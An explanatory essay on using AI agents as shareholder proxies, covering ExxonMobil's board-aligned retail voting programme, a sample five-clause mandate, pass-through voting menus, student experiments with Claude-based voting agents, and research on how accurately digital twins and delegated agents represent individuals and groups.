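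The programme may still represent many of its members fairly well. If 90% of voting retail investors back the board on everything, a fixed instruction to do so will seldom misrepresent them, and those who chose to join probably agree with the board more than most. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, objected mainly on behalf of everyone else. In a letter to shareholders, *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), he complained that the company made voting easy only for people willing to "robo-vote" with the board. The city's police pension fund had submitted a proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation*, to add independent options such as a general policy of voting against management or a customised policy.

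The company replied in *Comment on New York City Comptroller’s Politically Motivated Attempt to Mislead Shareholders* (2026) that it cannot legally help shareholders vote against the board's recommendations, because this would breach the solicitation rules and its directors' fiduciary duties. Levine had already answered that every proxy card has a box for voting against the board, and nobody thinks the box is a breach of duty. That answer is good but incomplete. Directors would be in an odd position if they administered standing instructions to vote against their own recommendations, and it would be more natural for someone else to hold those instructions.

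### The vote on moving to Texas

The programme's first big test was the annual meeting of 27 May 2026, when the board asked shareholders to approve moving the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas. Levine and others opposed the move, arguing that Texas law would let the board restrict shareholders' proposals and lawsuits. The company denied that the move was related to the programme.

Members in the programme's last published count had joined before they could have known about the move. The company filed its invitations on 17 September 2025 and was still promoting the programme in early February 2026. Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 shareholders with more than 3% of the shares had enrolled by 1 March. *Exxon shareholders approve legal shift to Texas from New Jersey* (Lee, 2026) places the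 announcement later that month, and Quartr's *Exxon Mobil (XOM) Proxy Filing summary* (2026) dates the company's filing on the plan to 10 March. Anyone who joined between 10 March and 7 April could have known about the plan, and their instructions counted too. The company cast all the members' votes on 8 April, nearly four weeks before the date on Levine's letter.

The company was carrying out the move through a merger, so only the "all matters" instruction applied. Members who had excluded mergers had to vote themselves or not at all. Members with the "all matters" instruction could override their instruction until the meeting, and the company had promised them an extra reminder before any vote of this kind.

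Their votes did not decide the result. The plan needed a majority of the votes cast, and ExxonMobil's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the final count as 71.2% support, with 2,216 million shares for the move and 897 million against. Three per cent of the company's 4,144 million shares is about 124 million. Even if the programme had voted all of those shares for the move, switching them to against would have lowered support only to 67.2%. About 660 million shares, or 16% of the company, would have had to change sides to defeat the plan. The "more than 3%" figure is imprecise, but the true share is not five times as large.

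In *TXSE Welcomes Exxon Shareholder Vote to Redomicile to Texas* (2026), the head of the Texas Stock Exchange nevertheless called the outcome "a decisive win for retail investors" and praised the company's approach. Large fund managers are a more likely explanation for the result. According to Bloomberg Government's *In Exxon’s Texas Move, Asset Manager Clout Eclipses Proxy Firms* (2026), Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together hold 22% of the shares, and some or all of them must have ignored the two main proxy advisers, which had recommended voting against the move. If all three supported the move, they could have defeated it by voting against it instead.

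The proposal to add independent options came up at the same meeting and got 23.5%. Both standing instructions covered it because it was neither a merger nor a contested election, so unless a member stepped in, the company voted that member's shares against giving members more options. This didn't decide the result either, since moving 124 million votes to the other side would have raised support only to about 28%. But a standing instruction is badly drafted if it lets the proxy vote on changes to the instruction itself, however few votes it controls.

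The programme could also grow. If retail investors hold nearly 40% of the company and don't vote three-quarters of those shares, almost 30% of all shares go unvoted. A programme that enrolled most of them would have been large enough to carry the Texas vote.

### A model mandate for an AI proxy

The investor's agent needs more discretion than a House proxy had, but tighter limits than ExxonMobil's members set. Her mandate could have five clauses.

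1. Subjects. The agent may vote the investor's shares on shareholder proposals about emissions and climate reporting. It supports a proposal if her record shows that she would.
2. Exclusions. The agent may not decide votes at airlines, aircraft makers, airports or companies that earn most of their revenue from them. It may not decide mergers, contested board elections, or any measure that changes shareholders' rights or this mandate, whatever legal form the measure takes. It refers all of these to the investor.
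3. Expiry. The agent's authority ends after twelve months unless the investor renews it. Doing nothing does not renew it.
4. Silence. If the investor's record does not settle a vote, or she does not answer a referral, the agent abstains and tells her that it has.
5. Override. The agent tells the investor how it intends to vote ten days before the deadline. Any vote she casts herself replaces the agent's. If the company changes a proposal, the agent decides again and tells her again.

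The agent's authority covers a narrow range of subjects because her record is narrow. She has said a lot about climate and nothing about executive pay, so an agent with authority over pay would mostly vote according to its own defaults. She can add other subjects later, or choose a ready-made voting policy for them.

The exclusions describe what a measure does because a company can often make the same change by different legal routes. ExxonMobil's members kept their vote on the move to Texas only because the company used a merger, and another route might not have been covered by the wording of the exclusion. The exclusion for companies that earn most of their revenue from aviation also covers the refinery that sells mostly jet fuel, at least if sales of jet fuel to airlines bring in more than half of its revenue. Under the clause, the agent returns these votes to her instead of voting no,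 because her exception for aviation didn't make clear whether she opposes such proposals or just wants to look at them herself.

A twelve-month mandate is a compromise. Most companies hold one annual meeting a year, so it covers about one meeting at each, which is close to what Rule 14a-4 allows a board. The SEC counts any request for a proxy as a solicitation, so a firm that invites investors to let its agent vote for them might have to follow the rule itself. State law is less strict. New Jersey limits a proxy to eleven months and Delaware to three years, but both states allow a longer period if the proxy provides for one.

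Busy people forget to renew short-term mandates, and then lose their votes or leave them to the fund manager. Letting a mandate continue by default is also less suspicious here than at ExxonMobil, where it helped the board that wrote the instruction. But an old mandate relies on an old record, and the provider may have replaced the model since. Renewal would take the investor a few minutes, mostly to review how the agent had voted.

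An agent that abstains whenever her record doesn't cover a proposal gives up some votes it would have got right, but it also keeps the model's defaults from deciding her vote, provided it can recognize those gaps. Abstentions don't affect the result on most proposals at ExxonMobil, though some companies count them as votes against. At those companies, she would do better to name a fallback, such as the fund manager's policy. Whether she chooses abstention or a fallback, she should write it into the mandate, for the same reason that the proxy card has its bold type.

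The ten days' notice also forces the agent to wait. An agent that votes on the day the proxy statement appears has read only the board's case, but one that waits a few weeks can also read the opponents' letters. However, an investor who gets hundreds of notices will stop opening them, and then she won't know when to override a vote. The agent could instead send one list a week, with the votes it found hardest at the top.

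## Learning what the person wants and turning it into votes

Under the investor's mandate, her agent should support a climate proposal if her record shows that she would. She still has to supply that record, and some ways take far more effort than others. She can pick a voting policy from a list in a minute or two. If she decided every vote herself, the fund would follow her wishes exactly, but she could spend weeks reading proposals. An AI agent should be able to learn enough from about an hour of conversation to vote roughly as she would.

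### Choosing a policy from a menu

The big index-fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street all offer pass-through voting through a menu of policies. The policy an investor picks applies at every company the fund owns. Most of the policies come from proxy advisers, firms that research company votes and advise investors how to vote. BlackRock opened its programme in 2022 and lists 16 policies, including two Catholic ones and one about climate. *BlackRock has expanded Proxy Voting Choice* (Abdel Majeid and Aguirre, 2024) describes the company's first trial for individual investors, which covered more than three million accounts in one large fund. State Street Global Advisors offers up to 11 outside policies.

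Vanguard offers a shorter menu of five policies. Its board-aligned policy follows each company board's recommendations, and mirror voting votes an investor's shares in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes. The adviser Glass Lewis runs the environmental, social and governance (ESG) policy, which favours more disclosure on those subjects. Another adviser, Egan-Jones, runs the wealth-focused policy, which rejects environmental, social and political proposals unless they directly add to revenue. The fifth option is the fund's own policy, which also applies to everyone who doesn't choose.

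Vanguard (2026) reports how investors who made a choice divided their money among the policies, and Vanguard (2025) gives each policy's voting record. The record below covers April to June 2025 and comes from a fund that tracks about a thousand large American companies.

| Policy | Share of assets, 2026 | Support for shareholder proposals | Support for executive pay | Support for auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
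| Board-aligned | 38% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Fund's own | 28% | 8% | 98% | 100% |
| Wealth-focused | 22% | 37% | 68% | 99% |
| ESG | 12% | 63% | 56% | 44% |
| Mirror voting | 1% | – | – | – |

An investor who cares about climate would probably pick the ESG policy. But that policy opposed more than half of the companies' auditors and 44% of their executive pay plans, and she has said nothing about either. She also can't make an exception for airlines. The policies' names can mislead too. The wealth-focused policy backed more than four times as many shareholder proposals as the fund's own policy did, which might surprise someone who chose it to limit activists' influence. Vanguard warns that policies involving judgement may produce votes an investor didn't expect.

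Few people choose at all. In 2024, about 40,000 of two million eligible investors, or 2%, took part in Vanguard's pilot. The number of participants then grew more than sixfold in a year, from 82,000 in 2025 to 507,000 in July 2026, but Vanguard also expanded eligibility from about 4 million people to nearly 22 million. The share taking part therefore rose only from about 2% to 2.3%, or from 3.4% to 3.8% measured by money. Yet in a mid-2026 survey for Vanguard, 55% of investors expressed strong interest in such programmes, as Almazora reported in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (2026).

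Convenience seems to explain part of this gap. In 2025, Vanguard's direct customers could choose a policy inside the account they already used, and those who did so held 9% of the eligible money there. Vanguard's figures imply a rate of only about 1.5% for money held through other brokers, though direct customers may also be keener on voting. Institutions, which have staff for this work, take part much more. BlackRock's clients use its programme for $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion eligible, or 23%. Some individuals also have a policy chosen for them by the sponsor of their retirement plan. Nearly 80 sponsors have joined Vanguard's programme, and their plans cover more than a million savers.

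BlackRock lets clients with separately managed accounts, which are portfolios run for a single client, apply a ready-made policy and then decide particular votes themselves. This option would suit the investor best, but it isn't available to her. If it were, she could choose the climate policy and decide the airline votes herself. She would still have to notice those votes among hundreds of others, which an AI agent could easily do for her.

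American regulators seem open to something like this. In December 2026 the SEC issued guidance accepting pass-through voting as an alternative to the fund manager deciding how to vote. Almazora writes that investors in such schemes can pick from a menu or state their preferences, and an agent that works from stated preferences seems to fit the second option. More than 900 funds offered pass-through voting in the year to June 2026, up from roughly 400 the year before.

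### Adding up the investors' wishes

Fulay and colleagues would give each investor an AI representative instead of a menu. The fund would ask her about her background and her views on particular policies when she joined and periodically afterwards. If it expected a run of climate proposals, it would ask about climate in advance. They recommend open-ended questions alongside multiple-choice ones, because her reasons help the model with proposals she hasn't seen. For example, the model learns much more if she explains that she fears for airline jobs than if she only ticks "except aviation".

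For each proposal, the fund weights the model's estimated probabilities of a yes by the investors' stakes and adds them up:

support = Σ *vᵢ* *P*(*yᵢ* = 1 | *xᵢ*, *p*), where *vᵢ* = *sᵢ* / Σ *sⱼ*.

Here *sᵢ* is the amount investor *i* has in the fund, so *vᵢ* is her share of the total. As before, *xᵢ* is the information the model receives about her and *p* is the proposal.

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a plain yes or no before adding. Suppose a fund has three investors, with 45%, 30% and 25% of its money, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Without rounding, support is

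0.45 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60.

With rounding, only the largest investor counts as a yes. Support falls to 45%, and the proposal loses.

If the probabilities are accurate and all three investors voted, the fund should expect 60% support on average. The 45% figure is the support under the single most likely set of votes, which has only a 38% chance of occurring. Any two of the investors hold a majority, so two yes votes are enough to pass the proposal. If the investors decide independently, the proposal has a 53% chance of passing, yet rounding their probabilities gives a failed vote.

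Rounding can cause larger errors in a large fund. If 10,000 investors with equal stakes each had a 40% chance of voting yes, about 4,000 would vote yes, but rounding each probability would give a total of zero. For an individual, rounding works better. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its principal would vote yes. If it votes all her shares yes, then on average 70% of them go the way she would have chosen. If it splits them 70 to 30, the average is only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). So a fund that wants an accurate total should use the unrounded probabilities, while an investor who mainly wants her own shares voted as she would have chosen should have her agent round.

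Fulay and colleagues suggest that the fund could either split its votes in proportion to support or cast them all with the majority. In the example, rounding would switch 15% of the fund's votes from yes to no if it split them, and all of them if it followed the majority. The existing menu programmes split their votes.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the model gives a 70% chance of a yes vote, people vote yes about 70% of the time. Fulay and colleagues cite research in which language models, given people's earlier votes on policy statements, made accurate and well-calibrated predictions of their votes on new ones. But they also cite evidence that models can predict the opinions of majority groups better than those of minorities. They propose asking investors to vote on real shareholder proposals and checking whether a model can predict their votes.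 The Stanford class ran a small test of this kind in 2026.

### How students trained their agents

When the instructors collected the students' own votes on the ten proposals, they did not mention that they would use these votes to test the agents, so the students had no particular reason to coach an agent on those ten.

In class, each student talked to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, about how they wanted to vote, and the course software saved the answers in a preference file for the agent. Each agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small version of the model, and returned a vote with reasons. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes five students who each found a different way to train their agent, although one of the instructors had expected most students to read some proposals and give simple answers.

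One student began with a paragraph about the issues she cared about most, such as labour and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed the agent kept returning to subjects the paragraph had already covered. She told it to ask ten quick questions that it expected her to find hard, and it moved on to gun control and health care. The agent later matched all ten of her votes.

Another student answered only a few questions and then asked Claude to challenge his values and make him defend them. Claude occasionally summarised what it had learned, and he responded to each summary. His agent also got all ten votes right. An argument like this might help the investor, because it would probably show whether she made her exception to protect jobs or because she distrusts airlines' climate plans.

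A third approach was to write rules. The student answered only five questions, but in each answer he explained how to decide, what evidence to use, which exceptions to make and where the rule stopped applying. He told the agent to extend his rule on emissions to pollution and deforestation, but to treat ESG separately. Writing rules is a good way to record an exception like the investor's. But it takes the most effort from her, because she has to know where her rule ends, and the agent may do badly on subjects she never thought to include.

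The student who asked his agent how it would vote on unanswered questions also asked what it had assumed about him. Until then he had let the agent choose all the questions, and its answer showed that those questions had been too narrow. This check takes a minute and could follow any of the other methods.

The last student had Claude read the newsletters she followed and write a "constitution" for her agent based on them, instead of answering questions about the proposals. This is easy for the student, but people also read writers they disagree with. An agent might learn from a newsletter about the airline industry where the investor works, but not how she wants it to vote.

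Most of these methods capture which way someone leans better than how much they care. That became a problem when the class put its agents into a simulated legislature, where they could trade votes.

### Two perfect scores

The agents averaged only 62%, so the two perfect scores stand out. *Training AI to Govern for Us* puts the chance of this at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents were flipping coins. A coin gets all ten votes right once in 1,024 attempts on average, so with 30 agents the chance of at least two perfect scores is about 1 in 2,450. The published figure would be right for 22 agents, so perhaps some students' agents did not take the test. Either way, coin-flipping is a very poor explanation for the two perfect scores.

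But the average score had already shown that the agents did somewhat better than coin flips. An agent that is right 62% of the time has about a 1 in 119 chance of getting ten out of ten (0.62¹⁰). Among 30 such agents, the chance of two or more perfect scores is 2.6%, which is still low but about sixty times the chance with coin flips.

A more plausible explanation is that some agents were much better than others. Suppose ten of them were right 86% of the time and the other twenty guessed at random. The average would still be 62%, but the chance of at least two perfect scores would be about 69%. An average can therefore be a poor guide for any one investor, whose own agent might be very accurate or no better than chance.

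The scores are much weaker evidence about which training method works. The instructors think the two best agents benefited from hard questions and debate, and they may be right, but the students chose their own methods. Someone with firm, consistent opinions is easier to predict and may also be more willing to argue with a chatbot. *Training AI to Govern for Us* gives no scores for the other three methods. Ten votes are also too few to rank agents, since an agent that is right 62% of the time will often score from five to eight. The instructors want to repeat the test, and they could learn more by assigning the methods at random and using many more proposals.

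### Telling an agent less than the truth

The students were trying to help their agents understand them. When several people's agents settle a decision together, their principals may do better by holding something back. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each send an agent to make a joint decision. Each agent starts from the model's default position, *g*, and moves towards what its principal wants, *θ*, as she reveals more. Its expected position is

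*wθ* + (1 − *w*)*g*,

where *w* runs from 0, if she reveals nothing, to 1, if she reveals everything. The joint decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person loses the square of the gap between that decision and what she wanted, plus the cost of explaining herself to her agent. In the model, this cost rises without limit as *w* approaches 1, so nobody reveals everything.

For example, suppose two investors are deciding what yearly emissions cut to demand from a company, and the default is 3%. Chen and colleagues model the burden of explaining as equivalent to −ln(1 − *w*) in their simulations. If both investors want 6%, a little more explaining gives each a benefit proportional to 9(1 − *w*) and a burden proportional to 1/(1 − *w*). They stop explaining when the two are equal, at *w* = 2/3. Both agents then ask for 5%, so the result is 5%, even though both investors wanted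 6%.

Both investors would be better off if they both raised *w* to about 0.76, but each relies partly on the other's agent and would rather leave the extra effort to the other. They still do better to send agents and accept 5% if the burden of taking part in person is more than about 2.1 for each of them, in the same units as the loss.

People reveal more when they disagree. If one investor wants a 6% cut and the other wants none, neither can rely on the other's agent, so both reveal enough to reach *w* = 8/9. Their agents ask for about 5.7% and 0.3%, which average to 3%, the same cut the two investors would have reached in person.

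In these examples, people hold back only because explaining themselves takes effort. But sometimes a person would gain by holding back even if it took no effort to talk to the agent. Suppose one investor wants 6% and the other wants 4%. In person, they would settle on 5%. If they send agents, the investor who wants 6% reveals enough for hers to ask for about 5.4%. The other investor tells his agent nothing, so it asks for the default of 3%, and the result is 4.2%, close to what he wanted. If he had told his agent he wanted 4%, it would have asked for that, and the result would have been 4.7%. Silence helps him because the 4% he wants lies between the default and the other investor's demand, so his agent's request for the default pulls the average back towards 4%.

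He might do better still by lying, since averaging gives him a reason to exaggerate, though Chen and colleagues do not model this. If the other agent asked for 6%, he could tell his own that he wanted 2% and get the 4% he actually wants. The other investor could exaggerate in the opposite direction in response. If the fund accepted demands between 0 and 10%, they would end up at those two extremes and get 5%, the same as if both had been honest. But each agent would now have a false record of what its principal wants, and might use it for other votes.

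The fund could remove this temptation by taking the median demand, weighted by stake, instead of the average. An investor who already wants more than the median cannot raise it by asking for even more.

Fulay and colleagues' formula has a similar weakness if the fund doesn't round the probabilities. In the earlier example, the investor with 30% of the money had a 0.4 chance of voting yes. If she knows she would vote no, she can exaggerate her opposition to her agent until her probability drops to zero. Total support then falls from 60% to 48%, and the proposal loses. With rounding she would gain nothing, because her agent would already count as a no. Exaggerating may also lead the agent to oppose similar proposals later that she would have liked.

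In a large fund, people have little to gain from these tricks, but they also have little reason to tell their agents anything. In Chen and colleagues' two-person model, with the costs used here, an investor whose counterpart stays silent tells her agent what she wants only if it is more than one percentage point from the default. With 10,000 investors holding equal stakes, the threshold in the same model would be about 71 points. Yet half a million people use Vanguard's menu, when by that logic almost nobody would. Presumably they want their own shares voted the way they think is right, whether or not it changes the result.

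Such people have no reason to mislead an agent, but they won't spend a whole afternoon instructing it. The investor could start with a ready-made climate policy, write a paragraph explaining her exception for aviation, and have the agent ask her ten questions it expects her to find hard.

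## Testing whether the agent speaks as the person would

After an hour of conversation, the investor's agent will have an answer for almost any climate proposal. Before she lets it vote, she should check that its answers are the ones she would give. This is simple for a yes-or-no ballot, because she can compare its vote with her own. It is harder when the agent argues for her in a group, because how closely its words match hers doesn't reliably show whether the group would reach the same decision.

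### Words, steps and outcomes

Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare three standards for an agent that takes part in a discussion. Suppose the investor belongs to a small group writing a joint letter to companies about emissions. In each of several rounds, the members comment on a draft and a mediator program revises it. Let *x* be the current state of the discussion and *u* what the members write next. The real members would write *u* with probability πₕ(*u* | *x*). If agents replace one or more of them, the probability becomes πₐ(*u* | *x*).

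The most obvious standard is to match the words, so that

πₐ(*u* | *x*) = πₕ(*u* | *x*)

at every point in the discussion and for every possible comment. This is too strict, because wording often makes no difference. If the investor would write "leave airlines out" and her agent writes "this shouldn't apply to aviation", the mediator will probably make the same change to the letter.

Jarrett and colleagues argue that matching words is also too weak a test. An agent that matched her words perfectly would produce the same letter, but real agents match imperfectly, and small differences can build up as the discussion goes on. An agent with a 95% chance of preserving her exception in each round has only a 77% chance of preserving it through five, and a test that compares single comments would miss this.

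Another standard is to match the effect of each step. Let *Q*(*x*, *u*) be any way of scoring a point in the discussion and what the members write there. The agents pass if

Eₐ[*Q*(*x*′, *u*′) | *x*, *u*] = Eₕ[*Q*(*x*′, *u*′) | *x*, *u*],

where *x*′ is the next state of the discussion and *u*′ is what the members write then. The equation must hold for every *Q* under consideration and for every mechanism, meaning the mediator or voting rule that turns comments into the next state. This is still too strict, because *Q* could be something trivial, such as the number of commas. Jarrett and colleagues prove that if the test covers every possible mechanism and every *Q*, only agents that match the words exactly can pass it.

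They prefer a standard that looks only at the final decision, ω. If *g*(ω) lists how good that decision is for each member, the agents pass when

Eₐ[*g*(ω)] = Eₕ[*g*(ω)],

again for every mechanism and every payoff function *g* under consideration. This is outcome equivalence: on average, the group's decision is as good for the investor as if she had been there herself. Her agent can phrase everything differently and still pass. To score an imperfect agent, Jarrett and colleagues take the largest gap between the two sides of the equation across all those mechanisms and payoff functions, so a perfect representative scores zero.

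### The DeepMind experiment

Jarrett and colleagues tested this standard on data from an earlier study, in which 2,290 people in the UK discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. In each of the 1,662 discussions, the participants wrote their opinions, a mediator built on a large language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

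The researchers trained two language models to write the critiques, one with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 30 billion. They kept 462 participants and the questions they had discussed out of the training data, so the models had to speak for new people on new questions. The prompt included the participant's opinion on the current question, the draft statement, and what the participant had written about other questions. Demographic facts worked poorly in place of those earlier writings and added little when used alongside them.

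In a discussion about a wealth tax, the real participant supported some sort of tax but warned that wealthy people would leave if it were too severe. The larger model made the same point in different words. The smaller one wrote "I agree with this opinion and think it captures the nuances", which leaves out the warning, the only thing the participant wanted to add.

The researchers then gave the mediator the models' critiques in place of the real ones, either for one randomly chosen participant or for the whole group. When the models lacked the special training, the final statements were significantly worse for the people the models replaced. With the trained models, the statements were little or no worse, even when the models replaced everyone.

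This result is encouraging, but nobody asked the participants what they thought of the new statements. Another billion-parameter model predicted how much each person would agree with them, and its mistakes could hide a real drop in agreement. The agents also wrote only the critiques, after the mediator had received the participants' opinions in their own words. The investor's agent has no such opinion to pass on when she has never seen the proposal.

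The mediator also tended to disregard critiques that differed sharply from the rest. Jarrett and colleagues had another language model compare the new statements with the originals. The score fell only 13% short of the best achievable when the weakest model replaced one participant, but 30% short when it replaced the whole group. A single agent may therefore have seemed to do well partly because its critique had little effect on the new statement.

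### A bad proxy that passes

A bad proxy can pass a test of outcome equivalence when the person's input would not have affected the outcome. Suppose five investors decide every proposal by majority vote. Four always vote yes and the fifth always votes no. If her agent voted yes every time, no decision would change, so it would get a perfect score while misrepresenting her on every ballot. Similarly, nobody with a hundred shares could have changed the result of ExxonMobil's vote on moving to Texas, so an agent that voted at random for such a shareholder would also have passed.

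This is a serious weakness because people with unusual views may have the most to lose from a careless proxy. A lone "no" can still matter to the person who casts it, and the company learns from it that somebody objected.

The definition can avoid this problem because it can cover many mechanisms at once. If one of them is a rule under which the investor alone decides, her agent can pass only by voting as she would, except where she doesn't mind which side wins. The experiment used only one mediator and one payoff model, so it could not test for this. For her ballots, the investor should count how often the agent's vote matches her own. If she sends an agent to a discussion, she should also check the outcome.

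### How well digital twins match individuals

Most of the evidence on how well an agent matches a particular person comes from surveys. In the original 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study, twins built from interviews matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. In a later version, which used the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, twins given both the interview and other survey answers matched 72.8% of a person's answers. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so the twins were about 92% as accurate.

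Relative scores like these make a twin look better than it is. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, which would have scored 75% by the same measure. A more informative measure is how much of the 20.2-point gap between that guess and the participants' own consistency the twin closed. The best-informed twins closed 13.5 points, or two-thirds of the gap, while twins with only demographic facts closed about a twentieth.

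The same twins were much worse at predicting what people did with real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the best-informed twins predicted people's choices no more accurately than guessing the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act when something is at stake. An investor who says she would accept lower returns for lower emissions might likewise vote differently when a proposal could cost her money.

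Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a tougher test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave each twin a person's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The topics ranged from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The twins scored only slightly better than a model that knew nothing about the person.

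| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Accuracy here gives partial credit for near misses. An answer one step away on a seven-point scale scores 83%, which helps random answers reach 62.9%. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers have twins who also give higher answers. Suppose two people rate something 2 and 4. If both twins answer 3, each is one point off and the twins don't distinguish the two people. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but the difference between them is correct. The 500 answers improved correlation more than accuracy, though Peng and colleagues point out that 0.20 is about the correlation between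 height and intelligence.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the model default than to the person's own answers. Switching the model to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not fix this.

Other twins have done better. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested theirs on 183 questions held back from a German household survey, and their best results were an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.59. Park and colleagues' best-informed twins agreed with the person more often (73%) than with a model that had no personal information (64%), the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found. These twins may have done better mainly because both tests drew on surveys much like the ones in the twins' records, whereas Peng and colleagues ran new studies on many subjects. A twin given someone's job and household can often infer other facts about their life. By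 the same logic, an agent's score on climate proposals is weak evidence of how well it would vote on executive pay.

Accuracy also varies between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found gaps of 6.9 points by education and 3.7 by income when twins had only demographic facts, but 2.7 and 2.6 points when they had interviews and surveys. Some of the remaining gap may come from the participants themselves, whose own consistency over two weeks differed by at least as much between those groups. A provider that reports accuracy by group should therefore also report how consistently each group repeats its own answers.

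### Accurate totals from inaccurate individuals

A fund that adds up thousands of agents' votes may get the total right even if many of the votes are wrong. Suppose agents vote on behalf of 10,000 investors with equal stakes, and somebody shuffles the votes so that each investor gets a stranger's. The total stays the same, but the votes are no longer connected to the investors they are supposed to represent. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of argument to distinguish accuracy about groups from accuracy about individuals.

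They found both kinds of mismatch in 12 experiments on the people and twins from the dataset that Peng and colleagues also used. One experiment measured how much the framing of a choice changes people's decisions. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among the people and 0.94 among the twins, which is reasonably close. But within each version of the experiment, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins' answers were almost no help in predicting who would answer above or below the average. In another experiment the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the 12, yet the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

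A newer model can predict the gaps between groups more accurately without predicting individuals much better. Wang and colleagues also had six models predict how American partisans rate the two parties and how they think the other side would rate them. From GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, the average error in the gaps between the parties fell from 44.8 to 23.3 points, but the correlation with individuals' answers rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. A newer version of the Chinese model Qwen also predicted the gaps more accurately, but its correlation with individuals' answers fell slightly.

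Researchers on augmented democracy, in which software agents help citizens take part in more decisions, often care most about the group's overall preferences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used choices 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on half of the participants predicted the other half's choices correctly about 69% to 77% of the time. They were more useful for estimating which policies the whole group liked. A random 5% sample, or about 13 people, captured roughly 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants, from a model trained on those 13 people, raised the figure to about 75%.

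How a group combines its votes also affects how much individual errors matter. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had older language models imitate voters in real elections. The models matched 84.5% of individual choices in two-candidate American presidential elections. In the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend a public budget and could spread points across many projects, the models' ballots matched only about 6% of the actual preferences, and 28% in a survey version of the vote.

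The winning projects matched much better, at about 70% under two rules designed to represent voters in proportion to their numbers. One of these gives every voter an equal share of the budget, to spend only on projects they support. The match was weaker under a rule that funds the most popular projects. The proportional rules tend to pick more winners, which makes a match easier, but they still matched better when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winning projects. A resident of Aarau could therefore be happy with the projects that won even if her proxy got almost all of her ballot wrong.

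Agents can predict most individual votes correctly and still get a group's total wrong if their errors mostly favour one side. If agents are wrong about 15 men in every 100, and 13 of those errors favour the Republicans and 2 the Democrats, the predicted Republican share among men is 11 points too high. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict the votes of 5,141 Americans in the 2020 presidential election from profiles that included ideology, age, race, gender and education. It got about 85% of individual votes right, and its overall Democratic share was off by 3.1 points. But its Democratic share was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, so the predicted gap between men and women was more than three times the real one.

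Asking Claude again did not help, because it gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Telling it not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community made one of the worst errors bigger. Among Native Americans, the predicted Democratic share went from 12 points too high to 26 points too high, although these figures are rough because the data included only 89 such voters.

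Leaving out some information worked better. Removing gender from the profiles cut the largest gender error by 42%, and removing education cut the largest education error by 64%, with almost no change in individual accuracy. But removing race moved the predicted Democratic share among Black voters from nearly right to 18.5 points too low. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that a fund should test each item in its investors' profiles before relying on it. It should also compare predicted and actual votes within groups of investors, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall total.

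### Baselines

An agent's score is hard to interpret without a simpler method's score for comparison. Gudiño-Rosero compared the models with a rule that predicts left-wing participants will always choose policies from Lula's programme and conservatives will always choose policies from Bolsonaro's. When left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's policies and one that was not in his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two policies from the same programme, for which the rule makes no prediction.

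For shareholder votes, the natural baseline is to follow the board. Suppose that always doing so would match 80 of the investor's 100 votes, and her agent matches 85. The agent has gained 5 of the 20 votes that the simple rule got wrong, or a quarter. In general, if the agent's accuracy is *a* and the baseline's is *b*, the share of the remaining errors that it removes is

(*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

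The investor's own consistency also limits how closely her agent can be expected to match her votes. If she would repeat only 95 of her 100 votes two weeks later, her agent has gained 5 of the 15 votes it could realistically have gained, or a third. She can estimate her consistency by voting on a few proposals twice, some weeks apart.

She should also choose a baseline that fits the votes the agent will cast. Most of the 100 votes might be routine director elections, on which she and the board agree. But her mandate covers only climate proposals, which boards usually oppose and she usually supports, so the baseline should be "always vote yes".

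### How many votes a test needs

Even with a good baseline, a short test gives only a rough estimate of an agent's accuracy. The Stanford class's test had ten proposals. If an agent matched the person's vote on eight of them, the result would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. An agent with a true accuracy of 44% would have about a 2.5% chance of matching at least eight votes, and one with a true accuracy of 97% would have a similar chance of matching no more than eight.

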